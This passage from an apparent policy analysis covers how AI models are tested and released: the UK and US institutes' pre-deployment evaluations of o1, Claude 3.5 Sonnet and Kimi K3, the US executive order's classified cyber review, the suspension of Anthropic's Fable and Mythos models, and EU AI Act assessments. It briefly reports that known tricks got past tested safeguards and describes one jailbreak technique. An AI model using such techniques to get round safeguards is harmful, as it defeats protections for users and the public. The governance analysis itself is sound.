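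The two institutes' joint test of OpenAI's o1 in late 2024 illustrates the remaining steps. The model is long out of date, but US AISI and UK AISI (2024) documented the procedure in detail. The institutes had limited time with the model before its release. Staff first ran rough versions of the tests on a practice set of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults in the setup that made the model seem weaker than it was. They adjusted the prompts, ran the full set, found more bugs, went back to the practice set and then ran everything again. These corrections mattered because the early copy of o1 had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. Each institute ran its own tests and they consulted each other, while specialists from the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency read transcripts of the model's hacking attempts.

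The American testers gave o1 40 puzzles from public hacking competitions, with ten attempts at each. It solved 45% of them at least once, against 35% for the best comparison model, a difference of four puzzles. The British testers used 47 challenges they chose themselves, most of them private. On those at "cybersecurity apprentice" level, the technical report gives o1 a score of 46%, the same as the best comparison model. But the institutes' shorter summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, gives it 36%. One figure is presumably wrong. An error like this does little harm in a research report, but it would be serious in a licensing decision.

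OpenAI received the findings before it released o1 on 5 December. They became public on 18 December, except for AISI's biology results, which AISI kept private. The institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that o1 was safe or fit for release. They had measured only some of its abilities, on a version that lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI planned for the public version.

OpenAI didn't have to do anything with these findings. A test from a few weeks earlier shows this more clearly because its results were worse. In US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, both institutes reported that known tricks usually got round the safeguards they tested. They shared their findings with Anthropic before the release, but Anthropic alone decided to release the model, which came out on 22 October 2024. That may well have been the right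 decision, since other models had the same weakness and this one's abilities were mostly close to those of models already on sale.

### A test from 2026

In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released it on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, which would let anyone download and modify the model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July.

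| | o1, 2024 | Kimi K3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Hacking, biology, software and AI development | Hacking only |
| Main limits | Short access, early version of the model | Few tests, because of the hosting setup |
| Example of a task | A puzzle from a hacking competition | A 32-step attack on a simulated company network, about 20 hours' work for an expert |
| Result | 45% of puzzles solved, against 35% for the best comparison model | 17 steps on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models |
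| Publication | 13 days after release | 7 days after release |

The tasks have become far more realistic. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, though the simulated network had no defenders and included a deliberate entry point. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards disabled, so the comparison shows what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

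The report arrived four days before the deadline for releasing the weights, early enough to inform a decision on whether to publish them, but neither institute could require Moonshot to delay.

Testers still sometimes can't check the final version of what they are evaluating. When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026, OpenAI updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

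### Narrower remits

On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its institute to reflect a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, insisted that its work would not change. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted critics including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body.

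The American institute got its new name that June. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It was also to compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign models, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The last task is odd for a testing laboratory, because a finding that an American model is dangerous could help a foreign government justify regulating it.

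Kyle's two claims conflict less than they seem to. The published tests of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from before the renaming, covered abilities and safeguards but not bias. So the main loss from the change was probably tests the institutes might later have added, rather than tests they cancelled.

CAISI's one assignment close to public life came from the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, which directed it to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and censor their answers. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained in August that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing those findings. The Kimi K3 report does not cover the subject.

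### Who reviews social effects

In a letter to the chair of Parliament's science committee, Kyle (2025) said that bias is addressed elsewhere, through a competition that funds technical remedies for discrimination and through the government's work on AI assurance. Neither requires a model to be reviewed before release.

Otherwise the task falls to Britain's existing regulators. The Information Commissioner's Office handles personal data, Ofcom handles online safety, the Financial Conduct Authority handles finance, and the Competition and Markets Authority handles competition and much of consumer protection. The four coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF).

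For the school chatbot, the Information Commissioner could ask who reads the pupils' logs. But none of the four regulators covers whether pupils learn less algebra, so the education authorities would have to detect that.

From April 2024 to March 2025 the forum piloted a free joint advice service for firms whose products came under at least two of the four regulators. DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025) reports that thirty firms applied, of which nine got full answers and eleven got partial help. The full answers took between 93 and 169 days, against a target of eight weeks (56 days). The pilot cost £1.27 million, or roughly £63,000 for each firm it helped, though some of that went on setup and marketing, which a permanent service could spread over more cases.

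The delays arose because firms struggled to frame their questions and some of the regulators' guidance was unfinished. One regulator led the drafting of each answer, but all those involved had to approve it, and their different procedures and appetites for risk also caused delays. Sharing drafts earlier helped because the regulators discovered their disagreements sooner. The forum also published its case studies faster by starting to write them while the answers were being prepared, instead of afterwards.

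The independent evaluators, from the Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services, were fairly positive. They found that firms understood the rules better and that the regulators had gained confidence in one another, and recommended continuing on a modestly larger scale. But the regulators' advice was informal and not binding. If they need three to five months to agree on that, a joint decision with legal force would presumably take longer.

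The forum replaced the service with a series of themed projects, beginning in October 2025 with one on AI agents, systems that plan and act for their users. Its March 2026 paper described how one agent can fall under data protection, competition, financial and online safety law at once, according to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*. The forum holds that existing law already covers such agents, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *DRCF paper on the future of agentic AI*. This position mostly concerns who is liable once a firm uses an agent. No regulator in the forum has the job of reviewing a frontier model's social effects before release.

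The American statement named no other body for this work.

### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 Amrith Ramkumar reported in the Wall Street Journal that the White House was reining in CAISI and that officials had told it to stop publishing its assessments of models. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. A week before the Journal's report, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the Treasury and two security agencies a classified testing process of their own. Some officials thought this process duplicated CAISI's existing work.

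The instruction had critics in both parties. Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the administration in a letter to let CAISI publish again where possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on the Chinese company DeepSeek had warned businesses away from unsafe models. The report on Kimi K3, another Chinese model, appeared three weeks after the letter, so the ban either had exceptions or didn't last.

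CAISI also lacked stable leadership. In April the White House removed the center's new head, former Anthropic employee Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

### Access or authority

There is a reasonable case for keeping these institutes powerless, because a company has much more reason to show a weakness to someone who will help fix it than to someone who may use it to block a launch. AISI's record gives this some support. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing in April 2026, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. Transformer noted that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for their 2026 models list several vulnerabilities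 that AISI found. The British government says companies use such findings to strengthen their safeguards.

A company can withdraw access that it gives voluntarily. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI first, though comparable American organisations had access, according to a Financial Times report relayed in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no public explanation. The British government replied, in a statement to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release only the previous week. That is true, but it provides no information about Mythos 5.1. Outsiders can't easily track refusals. When a parliamentarian asked which companies had given early access to their latest models,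 the minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, declined to give "a running commentary".

Others can also ignore the institutes' findings. CAISI tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent agency, forced the company to withdraw it, yet Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little influence on that decision.

How much access an institute could lose before a veto stopped being worthwhile depends on how often companies already act on its warnings. Suppose that without a veto it spots 80% of harmful models and companies act on half its warnings, so it stops 40% of harmful models. With a veto that it always used, it would stop as many even if resentful companies cooperated so badly that it spotted only 40%. But if companies already acted on 90% of warnings, a fall in detection from 80% to 72% would cancel the veto's benefit. The argument for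 an evaluator without a veto is therefore strongest for faults that companies readily fix, such as the holes that AISI finds in safeguards.

Neither institute has the power to block a model, so other factors must explain at least part of the difference between them. AISI has more money and staff, and Transformer also credited it with closer ties to the rest of government. CAISI could gain a good deal from the same advantages, even without the power to block a model.

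The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argued in 2024 that voluntary testing was failing to assure safety. It called for statutory powers and for tests in particular settings, run with the sector regulators. The powers could include a right to test models without a right to block their release. That right would have covered Mythos 5.1 if the law reached foreign developers, although a company could still comply late and leave the testers very little time. Testing with regulators would bring AISI's engineers together with people who know how schools or banks work, but AISI's move towards national security has made that partnership less likely.

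## United States control over model releases in 2026

CAISI can't block a release, but in June 2026 other parts of the US government began to influence when powerful models reached the public. The White House set up a voluntary review led by security agencies. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export-control law in a way that made Anthropic take two models offline worldwide. Critics say the two actions together amount to a licensing system. The order that created the review expressly rules out such a system, but the administration has kept the review's terms secret.

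### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), mostly concerns the government's own defences against hackers. Section 3 covers AI models before their release. It gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to produce a benchmark and a framework.

The benchmark is a classified process for testing a model's advanced cyber abilities. Three departments design it: the Treasury; the Department of War, through the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency; and the Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They must consult White House officials and the Commerce Department's standards institute, CAISI's parent. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".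 The director must consult CISA and two White House advisers, but need not consult anyone from Commerce.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The partners get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

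The government gets access to a model first, then the partners, then everyone else. The 30-day period ends when the partners get the model, although accounts of the order often describe it as a wait before public release. The order does not specify how long the partners have the model before everyone else does. A developer that used the full 30 days and then gave its partners two weeks would wait 44 days to release the model publicly.

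Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. It also has no rule for what happens if the government finds something alarming on day 29. Formally, the developer still makes the release decision and doesn't have to reply to the findings. This arrangement is about as weak as the EPA's discretionary power to consult other agencies on pesticides.

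The benchmark measures only cyber ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it. The process also includes no societal-impact review. If the model underlying the homework chatbot hacked well enough, the NSA might examine that ability, but no one would assess whether the chatbot helped pupils learn. The Congressional Research Service's briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a continuing shift from AI safety to AI security. It also warns that developers might decline to take part, that the criteria might be too narrow, and that the review might be too short to find the risks.

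Trump called off the signing of an earlier version of the order on 21 May, about three hours before the ceremony, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. He said he didn't want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reported that David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, had telephoned him that morning. Sacks purportedly passed on an industry worry that voluntary review could become a licensing requirement, although the leaked draft already contained a disclaimer on that point.

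Frazier and Rozenshtein discussed a 90-day window, which the signed order cut to 30 days. They quoted Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who noted that six models had recently come out in three months. At that rate, if every model were covered and used its full window, reviewers would be handling six models at any time under a 90-day rule and two under a 30-day rule.

### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

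The government's interest in reviewing models grew out of Anthropic's independent decision in April to hold back its Mythos model because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave the model to selected private organisations and, after negotiations with the White House, to the federal government. Ball and Frazier (2026) noted in *Kicking the Tires* that Britain's AISI found Mythos could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability. This is evidence against the view, held by some people, that Anthropic's decision was a publicity stunt.

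In June, Anthropic put a related model, Fable 5, on general release with extra safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the company received a directive from the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. It had ninety minutes to comply, according to the *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court filing by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that is suing the government for records. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. To make sure it complied, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

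The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company believed the government had acted because it had learned of a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Before the launch, the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's staff had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

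That account comes from one party, and the letter contained no evidence to compare it with. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the decision apparently followed a jailbreak report from Amazon, and called the decision arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold.

The directive's legal basis was shaky. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets the export bureau privately tell one company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China. But the directive covered all foreign nationals, and the letter didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

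Using a chatbot may not count as an export. Under US export rules, giving a foreigner controlled technology or source code in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But Fable's users receive only its answers, not its weights or code. The Bureau of Industry and Security had classified cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and had explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology isn't a release of it.

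Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic itself has often complained of this. However, the rules on exports to foreigners inside the country exempt object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.

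The company Legion LegalTech sued over the directive on 23 June. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that joint work on the risks had "yielded significant progress" and that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 was back worldwide on 1 July. It had been offline for 19 days.

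On 26 June, the date of Lutnick's letter, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only as a preview for a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. It had planned to open the model to all its customers, and had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand. Sam Altman announced the change on social media as "Bad news". Neither side published an order or named a law. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The restriction lasted about two weeks.

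### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. White House staff went through it with invited companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part in the process would learn the details.

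Some of the review framework's scope has leaked. Politico's sources said the vetting would cover only American developers' top products and exempt cheaper software, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the framework as covering models whose developers don't release their code. An open Chinese model such as Kimi K3 would then be exempt because it is both foreign and open, regardless of its hacking ability. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, said that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the text published.

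Protect Democracy asked for the text in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. But it had to supply an index describing each one, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarised:

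- The framework is seven pages long and carries the date 31 July.
- A draft of the executive order from 24 May, also seven pages, is the record that the government cites on the framework's legal authority.
- The other 28 records, from 25 June to 17 September, are messages telling AI labs which trusted partners had clearance to use a covered model before release.

The first message came a day before both OpenAI's limited preview and Lutnick's letter, and five weeks before the framework. So officials were apparently clearing early users before they had finished the rules for doing so. The government said it withheld the names because they came from confidential customer lists, which suggests that companies proposed partners and officials approved them. The index doesn't show whether officials ever turned anyone down.

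The government's main ground for secrecy is that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Protect Democracy argues that the order makes only the benchmarking secret. The text supports this, since it applies the word "classified" to the benchmarking process and not to the framework. However, it doesn't stop officials from classifying the framework for other reasons. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds as of 6 November.

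On 29 September the administration started a second voluntary scheme, when Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord on "self-policing". Each company would set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor to check them, and have a board committee read the auditor's reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that its text left open the possibility of making these steps law later.

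On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the signatories of the AI accord and agreed on deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to have an internal team and an auditor by the end of the year, and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The controls the White House described are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The reported terms give the government no say over a release and don't mention effects on work, rights or schools. They are closer to the companies' existing arrangements than to Executive Order 14409.

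### Who had the evidence and who had the power

| Episode | Who had test results | Legal power used | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos held back, April | Anthropic, then also AISI | None | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspended, 12 June | Anthropic, US government testers, AISI and private testers | Commerce's export controls | National security, without details |
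| Controls lifted, 30 June | Anthropic, which had worked with the government on the risks | Commerce's export controls | Progress on the risks and added safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 limited, 26 June | OpenAI, which had previewed its capabilities to the government | None made public | The government's request |
| Reviews under the framework, from August | The developers and, for cyber abilities, the NSA-led benchmark | None made public | Cybersecurity |

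In June the Commerce Department had both CAISI's testers and the export bureau's legal power. Even so, the suspension seems to have followed from an outside report about a single jailbreak rather than from CAISI's tests. This suggests that putting reviewers and deciders in one department isn't enough to connect them, so Freeman and Rossi's doubts about merging agencies apply here.

The executive order moves testing to the security agencies and leaves export controls with Commerce. This should bring in people who know more about cyberattacks. But Commerce can still act without waiting for the NSA's findings, or do nothing after a bad result, unless the secret framework has a rule against it.

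### The case for a voluntary, classified review

The administration's stated policy is to work with industry on security and to avoid stifling it with "overly burdensome regulation". A voluntary review fits that aim, and Frazier and Rozenshtein thought even the 90-day version was worthwhile despite its drawbacks. They conceded that participating companies would release models later and that choosing trusted partners would let officials favor some companies over others. But they expected that without a settled process, officials would still get access through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case, and that a serious AI-based cyberattack would then lead to a hurried overreaction. They wrote this on 26 May, and the Fable directive came 17 days later, though it responded to a jailbreak rather than an attack.

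An opinion column in Semafor defends the secrecy. It argues that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, so the government isn't hiding a real safety standard. In its view, the review mainly gives the government a head start on new abilities, which are worth keeping secret because they are useful for both attack and defence. It concedes that keeping the whole process secret doesn't inspire confidence, and that nobody approves medicines that way.

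The argument works for test questions and newly found software vulnerabilities, but less well for the rules. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, observed that export controls have long used public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. She suggested something similar for AI, with a public list of abilities that trigger a review and secret tests to measure them. A developer could then tell whether its model was likely to be covered, and an attacker would learn little.

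### Can the government compel a review?

Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, and Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, argued on 5 May that the president probably had no authority to force companies into vetting. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president put defence contracts first, pay for critical materials and gather information about industry, but compulsory disclosure of a model fits none of these powers well. They thought courts would likely reject the stretched interpretations needed to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act or the Communications Act.

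Under an alternative proposal, companies would voluntarily give CAISI their models two or three weeks before release. CAISI would warn CISA about serious cyber risks, and CISA could pay for emergency help to hospitals, towns and businesses. Companies would agree because they would get terrible press if they skipped the test and attacks followed. Just Security also argued after the order that courts would immediately obstruct any permit system without a plausible statutory basis.

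Ball and Frazier's list did not include export controls, which Commerce used five weeks later. Their view of the law may still be right, because the legal theory behind the export controls is also weak. But they underrated how much the government can achieve with a legally doubtful power before a court reviews it. Anthropic complied the same evening. The lawsuit came eleven days later, and Commerce lifted the controls a week after that.

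### Licensing in practice

In the Center for American Progress article, Adam Conner argues that the review is "voluntary" in name only. He grants that no single step created a licensing regime, but says the government now sets the standard, influences who gets a model early and tells companies when they can go ahead. He thinks the action against Anthropic works as a threat to all other AI companies, and points out that OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 just two weeks later.

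Conner accepts that the Fable order may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to provide a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and court review. He fears favouritism. In his hypothetical examples, officials secretly clear one political party as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other, or hold up a model while a rival in which the president's family has invested goes ahead. Anthropic also said on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

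The dispute is partly about words. An "is informed" letter imposes a licence requirement, so between 12 and 30 June Anthropic needed a licence to let foreigners use two models. GPT-5.6 is harder to classify, because nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had refused to wait.

A government request to delay a release can work like a licence requirement even if the threat behind it is fairly unlikely to be carried out. Suppose each day of suspending a model that customers already use costs a company three times as much as a day's delay before launch. A 19-day suspension like Fable's would then cost as much as 57 days of delay. Waiting 14 days would be worthwhile if refusing raised the chance of such a suspension by more than about 25 percentage points (14 ÷ 57). For a 30-day delay, the threshold would rise to about 53 percentage points (30 ÷ 57), so a longer request needs a more believable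 threat.

Conner is therefore probably right about June and July, when the example of Fable was fresh. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment from a geopolitical risk firm, also described OpenAI as acting under pressure from the administration. It is less clear that he is right about the framework. A government that has a regular way of examining models may have less need for sudden bans, as Frazier and Rozenshtein hoped. But the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes that the order, despite its disclaimer, lays the groundwork for mandatory review by creating a government test of when a model has become dangerous. The Center welcomed this prospect, though much the same one had alarmed Sacks.

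### One official sets and applies the standard

Mingyan (Iris) Liu raised a different objection in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The NSA director both sets the threshold and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside is in a position to catch a mistake. (The order's wording is loose. It gives the director "such a determination" just after mentioning the threshold, and Liu takes this to include the verdict on each model.)

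Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, act as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and defence contracts, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the federal scheme for authorising cloud services. The standards institute would publish the criteria for trusted partners.

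The assessors would be more independent of the companies than of the government, because the Department of War, which includes the NSA, pays for much of their work. They would be more useful if they built some tests of their own and checked whether the threshold made sense, instead of only rerunning the NSA's benchmark. Liu considers the delay from the proposal manageable, but a three-week assessment would use up most of a 30-day window.

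How much this matters depends partly on whether Conner is right. If the review is voluntary, a developer whose model is wrongly designated as covered can decline to take part. If the designation effectively decides when a company may launch, one official's unchecked error could delay a product for weeks. Wrongly leaving out a dangerous model is serious either way, because the government then loses the chance to examine it early.

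### What would settle the dispute

The framework's seven pages would be most useful if they covered what happens when the government objects to a release. A clause letting the developer release the model anyway, without penalty, would support the administration's position, while one that required clearance before release, or mentioned export controls as a fallback, would support Conner's. The text may well contain neither, and the companies' experience would then be better evidence.

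The 28 messages record that experience. If officials cleared every name on the companies' lists within a day or two, the process was closer to notification. If they often refused names, or kept applicants waiting a long time without giving reasons, the government was deciding who could use a new model. Comparing the refusals with the applicants' politics and business ties would also test Conner's fear of favouritism, which can't be tested from the text of the framework.

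The best test of whether the system amounts to a licence would be for a major developer to decline the review and release a covered model anyway. If the company suffered no retaliation, it would be hard to keep calling the system a licence, but another letter from Commerce that evening would be strong evidence that it is one. A court ruling on whether access to a model is an export would also matter, because a company would have less to fear from a threat that a judge had already rejected.

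The only record the government identified on the framework's legal authority was a draft of the executive order. If that draft cites no statute, Ball and Frazier's view that officials can ask but not compel would look stronger. Liu's objection would be better assessed by the benchmark's error rate, measured by how often the NSA's verdicts differed from independent testers' findings on the same models.

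Conner (2026) also asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban might explain why AISI didn't get Mythos 5.1, but AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra makes a general ban unlikely.

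## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and puts its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems. Some of these are parts of regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. Others are used for sensitive tasks, such as sorting job applications or assessing who should get credit. The EU has also published a draft of the form that banks will fill in before they use software to score loan applicants. General-purpose models have separate rules.

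The Act divides the work of assessing a high-risk system between its provider and its deployer. The *provider*, which develops the system and puts it on the market, must test it and show before sale that it meets the Act's requirements. The *deployer*, which uses the system, must in some cases assess how it will affect people's fundamental rights before using it for the first time. Data protection law may require a third assessment. For most of the sensitive uses, no public authority has to approve any of this in advance.

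These duties don't apply yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delayed them. The start is now 2 December 2027 for the sensitive jobs listed in Annex III of the Act, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, covered by Annex I. The regulation also changed how the assessments fit together.

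### Conformity assessment

The provider of a high-risk system shows through a *conformity assessment* that the system meets the Act's requirements for risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. As Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains, the provider must assess the system or have a notified body do so, declare that it conforms, attach the CE mark and register it in an EU database.

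A *notified body* is an independent organisation that a state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. Among the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as those for remote face recognition, can require assessment by a notified body. Providers of the other listed systems, including those for credit scoring, carry out the assessment themselves.

Part of this is safety evaluation as defined earlier, but the requirements also cover bias, which is closer to impact review. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act*, warned that experience of testing products against fundamental rights is extremely rare. They compared the Act with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which built on principles that companies already applied under an earlier directive, whereas AI providers have no such history.

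Technical standards should eventually help providers show compliance. A provider that follows a *harmonised standard*, one the EU has officially recognised, is presumed to meet the matching requirement. But the Commission published the first such standard for the AI Act only in late 2026, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), and that standard covers quality management. A provider can therefore show more easily that its testing process is well run than that its test results are good enough.

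### A bank buys a credit-scoring system

Suppose that in early 2028 a German bank buys a newly developed system that scores loan applicants. Providers of some Annex III systems can avoid the high-risk rules by showing that the system does only a narrow or preparatory task. But the exception never covers systems that profile individuals. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* uses credit decisions as an example.

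First, the software company tests how well the scores predict missed payments, looks for bias in the data, and writes up the results in a technical file. It then signs the declaration of conformity, keeps the file in case an authority asks for it, and gives the bank instructions for use that describe the system's accuracy and limits.

The bank then writes a *fundamental rights impact assessment* (FRIA). Most private companies that use high-risk systems don't have to do this. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone using AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The bank must describe:

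- the process in which it will use the scores
- how long and how often it will use them
- what kinds of people they will affect
- the specific risks of harm to those people
- how staff will oversee the system
- what the bank will do if the harm happens, including how people can complain.

The bank sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products on sale, but doesn't have to wait for a reply. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that in Germany the financial regulator BaFin has this role for banks' AI.

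The bank will also need a *data protection impact assessment* (DPIA), which the GDPR requires when a use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Mondaq's *EDPB Adopts Common DPIA Template* lists the minimum contents. The bank must describe what it will do with the data and why, judge whether this is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to individuals, and set out safeguards. It normally keeps the document, but if the risk remains high despite the safeguards, it must consult the data protection authority before it starts using the data. The authority then has eight weeks to give written advice, or fourteen in complex cases, and can forbid the processing.

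| Document | Who writes it | Who receives it | Must anyone approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical file and declaration of conformity | Software company | Kept for the authorities; the bank gets instructions for use | No |
| FRIA | Bank | BaFin gets the results | No |
| DPIA | Bank | Normally nobody; the data protection authority if high risk remains | No, but the authority can stop the processing |

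*Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (Pandit and Rintamäki, 2024) describes the DPIA as an approval process and suggests that the FRIA can also lead to an authorisation. This overstates both. The FRIA leads only to a notification. The DPIA leads to something like a veto only when the bank itself concludes that a high risk remains, which gives a bank that wants to avoid the authority a reason to conclude that no high risk remains.

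The software company declares conformity before it sells the system, and the bank completes its FRIA afterwards. If the bank then discovers that the system gives recent immigrants poor scores because they have short credit histories, nothing requires the company to reply to the FRIA. The bank can reject the system, have staff decide those applications, or go ahead anyway. The bank therefore both reviews the impact and makes the decision, much as AI companies do when they release a model. BaFin can investigate the system and order changes later, once the bank is using it.

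This notification duty is weaker than the EPA's duty to answer comments on its pesticide rules, because the bank only has to report its conclusions. Notification can still be useful, because if BaFin received FRIAs from fifty banks, it could see which ones had noticed a problem that the others had missed.

According to Data Protection Report, the bank also takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own brand on another company's high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose. A loan department that started scoring applicants with an ordinary chatbot would need to do the conformity assessment as well as the FRIA. The amended Act requires the original provider to supply documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to become a high-risk one, so the department might get little help from the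 chatbot's maker.

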